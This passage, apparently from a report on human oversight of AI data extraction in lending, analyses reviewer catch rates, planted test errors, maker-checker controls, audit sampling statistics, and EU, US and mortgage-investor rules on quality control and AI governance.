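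Holding reviewers accountable could make them try harder, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A bank could create the same pressure to agree if it questioned reviewers about every value they changed and never about the ones they accepted. Observation alone has limited effect. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video recording improved people's detection overall but did not reduce their tendency to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

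They also list other remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas a person had not yet looked at. These results matter for banks that want to slow their staff down. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that research by MIT and the Australian bank recommends "beneficial friction" to prevent over-reliance. A waiting period adds friction but doesn't require the reviewer to read anything, and a correction box adds it only for people who disagree with the machine. Typing the value from the page every time requires the reviewer to read the figure, and agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing.

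None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation could relieve boredom, but it won't help a reviewer who misunderstands the definition of income. Before reorganising shifts, a lender could test whether its reviewers catch fewer errors in their fourth hour than in their first. The test requires values that the lender already knows are wrong.

### Planted errors

Airports already test their staff this way. Software sometimes adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with this system detected more threats than airports without it, although the airports may have differed in other ways.

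A lender can plant wrong values in its review queue. For example, if two people have confirmed a gross pay of $4,200, the software stores that figure separately and shows the reviewer $4,700. It records whether the reviewer corrects the value and immediately shows them the result. It must then restore the original whatever the reviewer does, or the lender's test errors will end up in loan files.

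The share of planted errors that a reviewer corrects is an estimate of that person's catch rate. If a reviewer corrects 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. If the reviewer corrects 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%. At $0.20 per review, 200 planted values cost $40 to check, but they are still too few to reliably rank two reviewers whose catch rates differ by a few points.

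Easy planted errors give a falsely high catch rate. Changing a digit at random is simple to program, and participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of such errors. Suppose the invented lender's real errors are 30% wrong digits, 40% figures from the wrong cell and 30% misapplied definitions. At the catch rates from that experiment, its reviewers would catch

0.3 × 82% + 0.4 × 77% + 0.3 × 31% = 65%.

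A lender that planted only digit errors would expect about 580 of its 3,200 errors to remain after review, but about 1,130 would remain. It should plant each kind of error in proportion to its real frequency. Reviewers' past corrections are a poor guide to those proportions because they include few of the errors that are hard to spot. A careful second reading of a random sample gives a better estimate.

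Reviewers can also recognise planted errors. If gross pay is changed at random, the payslip's figures no longer add up, which triggers an alert. If the screen still highlights the original $4,200 on the page, the mismatch is easier to see than it would be after a real mistake. The most realistic test values are the model's own past errors, shown with their original confidence scores and highlights.

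Planted errors can raise the catch rate as well as measure it, but mainly for errors like the ones planted. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, one letter was the target in 80% of the planted screens and another in 20%. On ordinary screens, detection of the letter planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in planted screens. Eye tracking suggested that people directed their search towards shapes resembling the planted targets. A lender that plants only misread digits may therefore train its reviewers to look for misread digits without helping them catch figures taken from the wrong column.

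Planted targets seem to help mainly by making targets appear more common. They helped even when the software gave no feedback, but Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because people miss some of the planted targets without it. False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout.

Planting errors could be especially useful in an audit of auto-approved values. If a sample of 4,000 values contains 20 real errors, adding 100 wrong values raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2.9%, so the auditor meets an error about every 17 minutes instead of every 100. The lender can also correct its estimate of real errors for the ones the auditor missed. If the auditor finds 50 of the planted errors and 10 real ones, the catch rate is about 50%, so the sample probably contained about 20 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The lender also can't apply the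 50% catch rate to later audits without planted errors, because the auditor will then see far fewer errors and may miss a larger share of them.

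## Splitting the work between maker and checker

A lender whose reviewers miss 30% of errors might add a second reviewer. Banks have long done this for payments and changes to customer records, a control called maker-checker. Whether it works for extracted values depends mostly on what the second reviewer sees.

### The control in ordinary banking

Suppose a lender is about to pay out a mortgage. A clerk, the maker, enters the amount and the account number from the signed instructions. The software holds the payment until another employee, the checker, approves it. The checker must see the instructions as well as the entry, because a wrong account number looks as plausible as a right one.

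Separating the roles protects against both fraud and mistakes. An employee who can both enter and approve payments could send the money to himself. A colleague is also more likely to notice a misreading than the employee who made it, as in the Japanese transplant registry experiment. The software should therefore refuse an approval from the person who made the entry, even if that person is covering for an absent checker.

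An auditor should be able to reconstruct the check later. The record needs to show who entered the value, who approved it, when each person acted, which document each opened, and every earlier version of the value. If it contains only the two names and the final value, the auditor can't tell whether the checker read anything.

### When a model is the maker

When a model extracts the data, the people who control it could still use it to steal. Someone who can edit the prompt, the confidence threshold or the conversion rules can alter thousands of values without entering any of them, so that person shouldn't also approve the changes or review the values. The record also needs to list the versions of the model, prompt and conversion software in place of the clerk's name.

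A clerk's misunderstanding affects only the files that clerk handles, but a model may misread the same payslip design in every file where it appears. Checkers therefore need a way to report repeated errors as well as correct individual values.

A reviewer who changes a value, say from $4,700 to $4,200, becomes the maker of the new value, and under simple prefill verification nobody checks it. The invented lender's reviewers correct 2,240 errors a month. If they also wrongly change one in 200 correct values, they add 184 errors, so 7.6% of their 2,424 changes are wrong, almost the same error rate as in the original queue. Having a colleague check every change would cost about $485 and, at a 70% catch rate, remove about 129 errors. This seems a good place to start using maker-checker, because it would cost less than $4 per error removed.

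### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who is independent of whom | Error that passes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then one person | The person sees the model's value, so is not independent of it | A model error that the person accepts, or the person's own wrong change |
| Model, then two people | The people are independent of each other only if neither sees the other's decision | A model error that both people accept |
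| Person, then model | Each is independent if the model does not receive the person's entry | A mistake that the person and the model both make |
| Two models, with a person for disagreements | The models are independent only as far as their training and inputs differ | A mistake that both models make |

Having a person enter the values first gives the strongest separation between maker and checker. At $0.20 each, entering all 200,000 values would cost the invented lender $40,000 a month, compared with $8,000 for reviewing its queue. Entering only the five most important fields in each file would cost $5,000. As in blind re-entry, someone other than the person who typed a value should settle any difference between it and the machine's value.

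### Why a second approval may add nothing

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in the queue. If their misses are independent, they both miss 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3), so 288 of the 3,200 get through. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 30% get through, or 960 errors. The second review costs about $8,000 a month either way.

Between these extremes, the share of errors that get through both reviews depends on how many of the first reviewer's missed errors the second reviewer also misses. If the second reviewer misses 60% of them, 18% of all errors get through.

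A checker who sees only a value marked "approved" has nothing to compare it with. Even a checker who can open the payslip has less reason to do so, because the first review has reduced the share of wrong values from 8% to 2.4%. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and each reviewer may assume that the other looked carefully. The lender should show the second reviewer the page and hide the first reviewer's decision.

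Hiding the decision doesn't make the misses fully independent, because some errors are hard for everybody. Take the mix used earlier for planted errors: 30% wrong digits, 40% figures from the wrong cell and 30% misapplied definitions. At the catch rates from the emissions experiment, one reviewer misses 35% of these errors. Squaring that figure suggests that two reviewers would miss 12.5%. But calculating each type separately gives

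0.3 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0.23² + 0.3 × 0.69² = 17.4%.

More than four-fifths of the remaining errors come from misapplied definitions. A clearer definition of income, or a second reviewer with specialist training, would probably help more than another reviewer with the same instructions.

### Models as second readers

Medical researchers have tested models as the second reader because two people usually extract the data for a systematic review. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 22 questions about each of 11 papers, in two separate runs. Judged against an answer key that two people had agreed on, 92.4% of the answers were satisfactory and 5.2% contained false information. This met the standard the team had set in advance for a second reader, at least 80% correct and less than 10% false.

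That standard leaves out whether the model makes the same mistakes as the first reader. A second reader that is wrong 5% of the time is very useful unless it makes the same errors as the first, which would make it nearly useless. Jensen and colleagues also cite error rates of 17.7% for one human reader and 14.5% for two. If the two people had erred independently and every difference had been settled correctly, only about 3% of values should have stayed wrong. The two readers probably made many of the same mistakes or settled their differences badly.

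The two GPT-4o runs received the same grade on 98.2% of items that were in the papers, but on only 77.2% of items that were absent. Comparing two runs may therefore expose some invented values, since a model that invents a value in one run may not do so in the other.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Elicit, an AI tool for research papers, on 90 items from 30 articles. GPT-4o made mistakes on 14 items and Elicit on 10, including small omissions. Both were wrong on four items, more than the one or two expected if their errors were independent, but they made the same mistake on only one. Comparing their answers would therefore have exposed 13 of GPT-4o's 14 errors.

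With so few errors, the true share that Elicit would repeat could be anywhere from under 1% to about a third. All the items that both tools got wrong were in tables, which is a concern for payslips and bank statements. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose replacing the second human extractor with a model and having that person settle differences between the model and the first extractor.

Both studies used 2024 models on research papers. The other 2025 figure comes from trivia and science questions, where a Llama model repeated 9.6% of a Qwen model's constant errors. In 2026, Jin and colleagues found that agreement between two models was one of the most informative signals in OCBC's confidence score. In one case, Gemini confused a document's sender with its recipient at a stated confidence of about 0.95, while the other model had the right name. But they don't report how many errors both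 models made. That number may not be low, since the four models in a 2026 study of photographs in consumer disputes tended to miss the same fakes.

The invented lender can calculate how much overlap between two models' errors it could tolerate. Suppose it replaces its threshold with two models, each wrong on 2% of the 200,000 values, and sends every disagreement to a person who settles 90% of them correctly. For simplicity, assume that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong value.

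| Share of each model's errors that the other repeats | Errors nobody sees | Disagreements to settle | Settled wrongly | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 7,200 | 720 | 1,120 |
| 30% | 1,200 | 5,600 | 560 | 1,760 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 2,400 |

The present system leaves 1,760 errors after 40,000 reviews. Two models would leave fewer errors with less than a fifth of the reviews, as long as they shared less than 30% of their mistakes. If they shared more, the process would leave more errors but look better, because reviewers would have fewer disagreements to settle.

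A lender can use labelled documents to measure the share of one model's errors that the other repeats. In a sample of 5,000 values, a model with a 2% error rate makes about 100 errors. If the other model repeats ten of them, the true share is plausibly between 5% and 18%. Models from different suppliers seem the better choice, and both should read the page image instead of the same OCR text.

### Rules on human oversight

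Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, however, since clinicians have followed wrong advice even after researchers warned them that the system was unreliable.

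The article requires checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two people must verify the match separately before anybody acts on it. The article has no equivalent requirement for lending.

Article 14 does not yet apply to credit scoring of individuals, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed its application from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements will apply to a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Lenders will need to know whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. The technical standards are also late, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of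 those for high-risk systems had appeared.

Whether Article 14 covers a document tool depends on how the tool's output is used. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which can be exempt from high-risk classification. The exemption doesn't apply if the tool belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A model that extracts an applicant's income for an AI credit score would probably be high-risk, while a separate tool that only sorts documents by type could be exempt. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself change the classification.

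The European Commission also says that tools that score or rank input data do not qualify as performing narrow procedural tasks. Its example is sorting data by usefulness, so it is unclear whether a confidence score for a reading would count as such a score. Tools that flag errors in finished human work can qualify for another exemption, which may favour having a person enter a value before a model checks it. The credit-scoring category excludes systems that assess only companies and systems meant mainly to detect fraud, such as forged payslips. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 30 July.

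US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The OCC, which supervises national banks, explains in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, nor simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The language model that reads a payslip and the rule that checks its sums are therefore both outside the guidance. A classifier that calculates confidence scores seems to fit the definition of a model, since it uses statistics to produce a numerical estimate. It could be the only part of the extraction process that the guidance covers.

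The guidance is not binding even for that classifier, and the OCC states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Banks still have to decide how to control the excluded tools. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management and governance should guide those controls. In April the agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

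The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises OCBC, took a broader approach in the AI risk management guidelines it proposed in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents, and include human oversight among the controls that financial institutions should apply. A bank would therefore have to consider oversight of both the model that reads the payslip and the classifier that scores the reading.

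## Sampling finished files, and the mortgage quality control model

A second reviewer helps only with values that reach the review queue. At the invented lender, 160,000 values a month meet the confidence threshold and go straight into loan files, and 800 of them are wrong. An underwriter may notice a few. To estimate the number of errors, somebody has to check the values in a sample of finished files against the documents. The same audit shows roughly how many errors remain among the reviewed values, which the lender can't learn from the reviewers' corrections.

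### Random and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every value has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong values estimates the error rate of all the values the lender sampled from. A targeted sample focuses on values where the lender expects more errors, such as those from unfamiliar payslip designs or with confidence scores just above the threshold. It usually finds more errors for the same effort, but its error rate applies only to the kind of value the lender targeted.

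The redesigned payslip supplied 5% of the auto-approved values, and a tenth of those were wrong, which raised the tier's error rate to 0.98%. A random sample of 300 auto-approved values would contain about three errors, one or two of them from the new design, and an auditor would probably not see the pattern. A sample of 50 values from the new design alone would contain about five errors, which would make the pattern obvious. But the lender would overstate the problem tenfold if it reported that sample's 10% error rate as the rate for the whole tier.

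Software should draw the random sample, since an auditor who picks the files may avoid the long or untidy ones. The sample also has to include fields the model reported as empty, because otherwise the audit would miss values the model overlooked.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of all values is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn values contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample. The solution is very close to

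p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean values, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

If the true error rate is 0.5%, as in the invented lender's auto-approved tier, a sample of 300 contains no errors 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.22). A manager who saw a sample with no errors might conclude that the whole tier was free of them, when 800 values a month were wrong.

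Requiring a sample with no errors also fails many good systems. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5%, the lender needs 600 values without an error, but a tier with a true error rate of 0.25% would produce such a sample only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors would fail fewer good systems. The table gives the approximate sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Values needed to support "below 1%" | Values needed to support "below 0.5%" |
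|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 775 | 1,550 |

With 1,550 values and up to three errors allowed, the tier with a 0.25% error rate would pass 46% of the time. But the lender has to fix the sample size in advance. If it starts with 600 values, finds an error and keeps adding values until the result is good enough, its real confidence is below 95%.

These calculations treat the values as independent, and values from the same file usually aren't. The standard correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the estimate:

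design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of values auditors read in each file and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same file. Suppose auditors read 500 of the invented lender's files, with an average of 32 auto-approved values in each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55, so the 16,000 values carry as much information as about 6,300 independent ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, the 95% range widens from 0.39–0.61% to 0.33–0.67%.

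Auditors could get the same precision by reading 6,600 values, two in each of 3,300 files, but they would have to open many more files. The same error can also appear in payslips from one employer across different files, which would widen the range further.

### Errors that auditors miss

Auditors overlook errors for the same reasons that reviewers do, and every error they miss makes the process look better than it is:

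reported rate = true rate × auditor's catch rate

An auditor who misses 30% of errors reports an error rate of 0.35% when the true rate is 0.5%. If the lender's limit for its auto-approved tier is 0.5%, a tier with a true rate of 0.65% would appear to be at about 0.46% and would pass. Clean samples also become weaker evidence. When the auditor catches only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 values shows only that the error rate is likely below 1.4%. The lender would need about 430 apparently clean values to support a claim that it is below 1%.

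If the lender knows the catch rate, it can estimate the actual error rate by dividing the reported rate by the catch rate. Planting errors is one way to estimate the catch rate. Blind re-entry can raise it, and an audit sample is small enough to keep the extra work manageable.

Auditors can also mark correct values as wrong. In a sample of 16,000 auto-approved values with 80 errors, an auditor with a 70% catch rate finds 56. If the auditor also wrongly marks one in 1,000 correct values, that adds 16 false alarms. A second person can re-read all 72 reported errors in under an hour at 30 seconds each, so there is little reason to skip this step. The second reading removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the 24 errors the auditor missed.

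### Sampling each tier separately

A single random sample of 3,000 values from the invented lender would contain about 2,400 auto-approved values and 600 reviewed ones. The lender can learn more by choosing how many values to sample from each tier, a method called *stratified sampling*. It then weights each tier's error rate by the tier's share of all values.

| Tier | Share of all values | Values sampled | Errors found | Error rate | Share × rate |
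|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved | 80% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.40% |
| Reviewed | 20% | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 0.48% |
| Combined | 100% | 3,000 | 34 | | 0.88% |

Dividing 34 errors by 3,000 values gives 1.13%, which is too high because reviewed values are overrepresented in the sample. The weighted figure of 0.88% has a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 1.2% if the values are independent. A two-to-one split is close to the best for estimating the combined rate here. The best split samples each tier in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the tier's error rate, so the smaller tier gets more values than its size alone would give it because its error rate is higher.

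If auditors catch a different share of errors in each tier, the lender should correct each tier's error rate before combining them. Suppose auditors catch 70% of errors among reviewed values but only 50% among auto-approved ones, where errors are rarer. The uncorrected error rates would be 1.68% and 0.25%, and combining them would give 0.54% instead of the true 0.88%.

Important fields need a sample of their own. Five hundred files contain 20,000 values but only 500 gross incomes, of which about 400 would be auto-approved. Even if all 400 were correct, the lender could claim only that fewer than 0.75% of auto-approved incomes were wrong. To claim fewer than 0.5%, it would need 600 auto-approved incomes, all correct, from about 750 files. It could skip the other 39 fields in the extra 250 files.

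### Quality control in US mortgage lending

US mortgage lenders already sample finished files because the companies that buy their loans require it. The two largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government controls. At the end of January 2026, Fannie Mae accounted for about $3.5 trillion of outstanding mortgage-backed securities and Freddie Mac for about $3.06 trillion, according to American Banker's *GSEs ease prefunding rules, extend manufactured housing terms*.

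Fannie Mae publishes its requirements in numbered topics of a *Selling Guide*. The main one for finished loans is Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026). It requires lenders to select loans at least monthly and gives them two options for the random sample:

- 10% of the month's loans.
- A statistical sample with 95% confidence, 2% precision and a "statistical statement of six months".

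The second option can mean far fewer files. If the precision applies to six months of loans together, as the wording suggests, the usual formula for the total sample is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.02²

where p is the expected share of loans with a defect. For a lender that expects 5%, this gives 456 loans, or 76 a month. The invented lender would have to review 500 a month under the 10% option. Its 76 files would contain only about 12 errors among auto-approved values.

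A precision of two percentage points is also coarse. A lender that measured a defect rate of 2% could have a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 4%. Six months of 10% samples, or 3,000 files in total, would narrow that to between 1.5% and 2.5%.

Every loan in the random sample must have a full-file review. Lenders sample the loans they originate separately from those they acquire from other firms, although Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) exempts lenders with 100 or fewer third-party loans a year. They must also draw a targeted sample, which Fannie Mae calls *discretionary*. This must include loans with a high risk of fraud or misrepresentation, such as those on which the borrower stops paying soon after closing. Fannie Mae (2019) also combines random and targeted samples when it reviews the loans it has bought.

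The whole cycle, including time for the lender's staff to dispute findings, must end within 90 days from the month in which the lender paid out the loan. That schedule is reasonable for judging loans but slow for catching extraction errors. If the redesigned payslip first appeared in early September, the report on September's loans could arrive at the end of December. By then the system could have made about 3,200 unreviewed errors on the new design. Checking a small weekly sample of auto-approved values would expose the problem much sooner.

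*Prefunding* reviews take place before the lender completes the loan, when it can still correct the file. Lenders previously had to review at least 10% of the prior month's closings or 750 loans, whichever was smaller, so a lender with 5,000 closings had to review 500. Since 1 July 2026 there has been no fixed minimum. Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) still requires some full-file reviews and selections from every production channel each month, and Fannie Mae can impose a minimum on a lender whose sample is inadequate. Lenders may add *component reviews*, which examine one element such as income. These seem well suited to checking auto-approved incomes, because the auditor can cover many more files.

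### Checking the facts again

A full-file review of a finished loan includes *reverification*, in which the lender checks the loan's information again with employers, banks and other sources. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-03, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Reverifications* (2025) covers income, employment, assets, credit history, the property and occupancy. If the new information differs from what the underwriter used, the lender must underwrite the loan again.

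Reverification is probably the strongest part of the system for checking extracted data. If the model misread gross pay as $4,700 and the employer confirms $4,200, the two figures will differ even if the auditor never looks closely at the payslip. But few values have an outside source to check against, and only a fraction of the loans are reverified.

The April 2026 announcement narrowed the requirement further. Lenders now have to reverify only the random sample, though they can still choose to reverify loans in targeted reviews. They don't have to reverify income data that came directly from an approved vendor, or assets that such a vendor verified. They need tax transcripts only for loans where the borrower qualified with tax returns. The exemptions for vendor data make sense, since no model had to extract the data from a document and duplicate requests would add little. Dropping the requirement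 for targeted reviews is harder to justify for error detection, because lenders most expect to find errors in those files.

### Defect grades and reports

Auditors grade loans by the severity of their defects. Fannie Mae's *D1-1-01, Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) requires the most severe grade for loans with defects that made them ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. The lender defines the other grades. It must report an ineligible loan to Fannie Mae within 30 days of confirming that the loan is ineligible.

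The lender also sets a target defect rate for the highest grade, compares its results with the target at least quarterly and reviews the target at least once a year. Fannie Mae expects the target to be as low as is reasonable, based on a formal cost-benefit analysis, but not zero. Lenders define the lower grades differently, so only rates for the highest grade can be compared between companies, and only roughly.

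Fannie Mae's *D1-1-03, Lender Quality Control Reporting* (2026) requires lenders to give managers a written report every month. The report must include the size and selection criteria of each sample, a summary of the results and at least three months of defect trends. A lender that pays a vendor to audit its loans must also include the results of a 10% review of the vendor's work. This review could reveal errors that the vendor missed, provided the reviewer reads the documents without seeing the vendor's audit.

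### Freddie Mac and FHA rules

Freddie Mac's quality control rules are in Chapter 3402 of its guide. Freddie Mac summarises the required program as having written procedures, independence from underwriting, reverification or re-underwriting, and effective sampling and reporting. Earlier versions had much the same structure as Fannie Mae's rules. From December 2011, Freddie Mac required random, targeted and discretionary samples, according to CLA's *Freddie Mac Updates its Quality Control Requirements*. Freddie Mac's *3402.5* (2016) let lenders reverify information in writing or by speaking to the source.

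The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, and its rules are in Handbook 4000.1 from HUD, the US housing department. FHA's *V.A.3.c. Origination and Underwriting Loan File Compliance Review* (2015) required lenders to resolve any discrepancy found before closing. It also required field reviews of the property appraisals for 10% of the loans in the monthly post-closing sample, so a lender that sampled 500 loans would have reviewed 50 appraisals in the field. These rules may have changed since, so a lender should take its sample sizes from the current text.

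### Would a defect grade reveal extraction errors?

Under the 10% option, the invented lender reviews 500 files a month. They contain 20,000 values and about 176 errors, 80 of them auto-approved and 96 from the review queue. Most of these errors would never affect a loan-level grade.

If errors fall evenly across the 40 fields and five fields matter for the lending decision, only 22 of the 176 errors are in those five. Many of the 22 would still leave the loan eligible. For example, if an applicant has monthly debt payments of $1,680, including the new mortgage, correcting gross monthly pay from $4,700 to $4,200 raises the debt-to-income ratio from 36% to 40%. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) gives an example of an error large enough to matter, in which monthly income falls from $10,000 to $7,000 and the ratio rises from 37% to 53%.

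If one in ten of the 22 errors made a loan ineligible, auditors would find about two such loans, a top-grade defect rate of roughly 0.4%. That rate measures ineligible loans accurately but is nearly useless for monitoring extraction. If the model's errors doubled, the expected number of ineligible loans would rise from about two to about four, but four or more would turn up in 18% of months even if nothing had changed. The count of wrong values would rise from 176 to 352, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

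A lender can therefore use the same 500 files for two measurements. Auditors can grade each loan as Fannie Mae requires and also record every wrong value, along with its field, its document type and whether anybody reviewed it. Fannie Mae's 2023 guidance supports recording this detail, as it recommends tracking defects of every severity to find process failures. However, the April 2026 announcement removed the requirements to report trends for every severity level by category and subcategory, and to name root causes in action plans. A lender that cut its reports to the new minimum could lose the information most likely to reveal a repeated extraction error.

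### What the auditor sees first

The audit is more reliable if the auditor reads the payslip before seeing the extracted income. Fannie Mae's prefunding rule requires auditors to check the data entered into the automated underwriting system but does not specify the order, so an auditor could start from the payslip or from a screen that already shows an income of $4,700.

Vendors are promoting the second arrangement. An October 2026 advertisement in Mortgage News Daily's *Non-Agency U/W, Borrower Retention, AI Governance Tools; Conventional News* described AuditGenius, a product from the mortgage services company Indecomm. The software completes the audit checklist and links each finding to a supporting page. Auditors then confirm the findings "instead of redoing them". Indecomm reports that its own prefunding reviews used to take up to two hours and now take about 15 minutes.

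That saving would let a lender audit several times as many files. But auditors who confirm findings are doing prefill verification, and have the same tendency to agree. The audit software may also repeat the extraction model's mistakes. If it repeats 30% of them, and auditors catch 70% of the rest, a true error rate of 0.5% would appear as about 0.25% (0.5% × 0.7 × 0.7). The advertisement gives no catch rate.

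A lender could keep most of the saving by using such software on targeted samples and having people read the important fields blind in the random sample. Reading five fields in each of 500 files would mean 2,500 values a month. At about $0.30 each, including the time to settle mismatches, the work would cost about $750 a month.

Fannie Mae's *D1-1-02, Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2026) requires all quality control employees to be independent of the production staff. This protects against pressure to approve a colleague's loans, but an independent auditor can still anchor on a number the machine has supplied.

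### Mortgage investors' rules on AI

Both companies now have rules on lenders' use of AI. Freddie Mac issued its rules in 2025, and they took effect on 3 March 2026. They apply to companies that use AI or machine learning for loans they sell to it or service for it, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025) lists the rules' aims as transparency, accountability and ethical stewardship. Lenders Compliance Group (2026), a consultancy that offers its own AI policy program, says the bulletin behind the rules means AI is no longer optional. That seems to be a misreading, since the rules apply only to companies that choose to use AI.

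Fannie Mae followed on 8 April 2026 with a letter, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Its requirements took effect on 6 August (Cooley, *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*), and Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists a further update on 21 October. The April version requires lenders to have written policies for developing, using and maintaining AI systems and for measuring their risks. A named owner must review the policies at least once a year. Lenders must hold their vendors to standards at least as protective, and tell Fannie Mae on request which types of AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

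These duties cover language models that read payslips, although the 2026 guidance from US bank supervisors does not. But the April letter sets no maximum error rate and does not require lenders to sample AI output. A lender could comply by having a well-written policy, without measuring errors in its auto-approved tier. If Fannie Mae asked about safeguards, a measured error rate for each tier would be a much better answer than the policy alone.

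The software vendor TRUE argues that extraction accuracy and confidence scores are no longer enough. According to National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*, the company recommends recording where each value came from, how the lender validated it independently, whether a user changed it and how it entered the lender's main system. TRUE has a commercial interest in this advice, but sampling by tier depends on the same record. If the loan system stores only the final income figure, the lender can't tell which incomes nobody reviewed, so it can't sample them.

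## Enforcement cases on failed quality assurance of customer files

Banks also re-examine the files they keep under money-laundering law. When those checks fail badly enough, a regulator may fine the bank and publish what happened. Three such cases, at Santander UK, Coinbase and Monzo, include explicit findings on quality assurance. Regulators publish failures, not successes, so the cases can't show how often quality assurance works. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said its July 2025 fine on Monzo was its tenth on a bank in four years for weak financial crime controls.

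### What a complete file holds

*Customer due diligence* means establishing who a customer is, why they want the account and how much money-laundering risk is involved. For a company, the bank must also find out what the business does and who owns or controls it. Higher-risk customers need *enhanced due diligence*, which can include evidence of where their money comes from and approval by a senior manager. The bank later compares the customer's transactions with the activity it expects based on the file, so a wrong entry in the file also weakens monitoring.

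A quality check can test whether each part of the file is present or whether it is right.

| Part of the file | Test that it is present | Test that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The file has a copy of a passport | The passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant |
| Address | The address has a UK postcode | The customer lives there |
| Business | The file has an industry code | The code fits the company's website and public record |
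| Expected activity | The file has a monthly amount | The amount is plausible for that business |
| Risk rating | The file has a rating | The facts in the file support the rating |

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) to Santander UK describes the usual division of this work as three lines of defence. The business unit that takes on the customer manages the risk, a compliance team monitors whether the unit follows the rules, and a third group, often internal audit, tests whether the controls work. Any of the three can carry out quality assurance, and banks often outsource part of it.

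### Santander UK's quality review team

The case covers small business customers from the end of 2012 to October 2017, when Santander had about 566,000 of them. A local manager completed a checklist for each applicant and chose a four-digit code for its industry, which helped determine the risk rating. A colleague in the branch then did a form of maker-checker review, but confirmed only that the manager had properly seen and verified the identity documents.

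The papers went next to a quality review team at a separate company in the Santander group. Santander's policy was for the team to check every application made in a branch, but by the end of 2012 it was checking only 25%. The team's contract set processing deadlines, and its reports to senior managers focused on whether it met them. The reviewers checked that the local manager had completed the checklist correctly, but not whether the information was true.

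The FCA follows one application through this process. In May 2013 a company opened an account to receive about £5,000 a month. The papers gave several different accounts of its business:

| Source | Business |
|---|---|
| Application form | Translation service |
| Companies House, the UK company register | Financial intermediation |
| Commercial information provider | Other financial services |
| Insurance document | Travel agency |
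| Website address | Included "FX", a common abbreviation for foreign exchange |

The quality reviewer marked the application "compliant first time", although the review form had an option for missing or incorrect business information. The company was in fact transmitting money for its own clients, a type of business that Santander generally refused to take on. About £269 million passed through the account before it closed in 2017. The quality review was only partly to blame for that total. In March 2014, when about £26 million had passed through, the bank's investigators worked out the company's real business and recommended closing the account, but the bank did not act on their advice.

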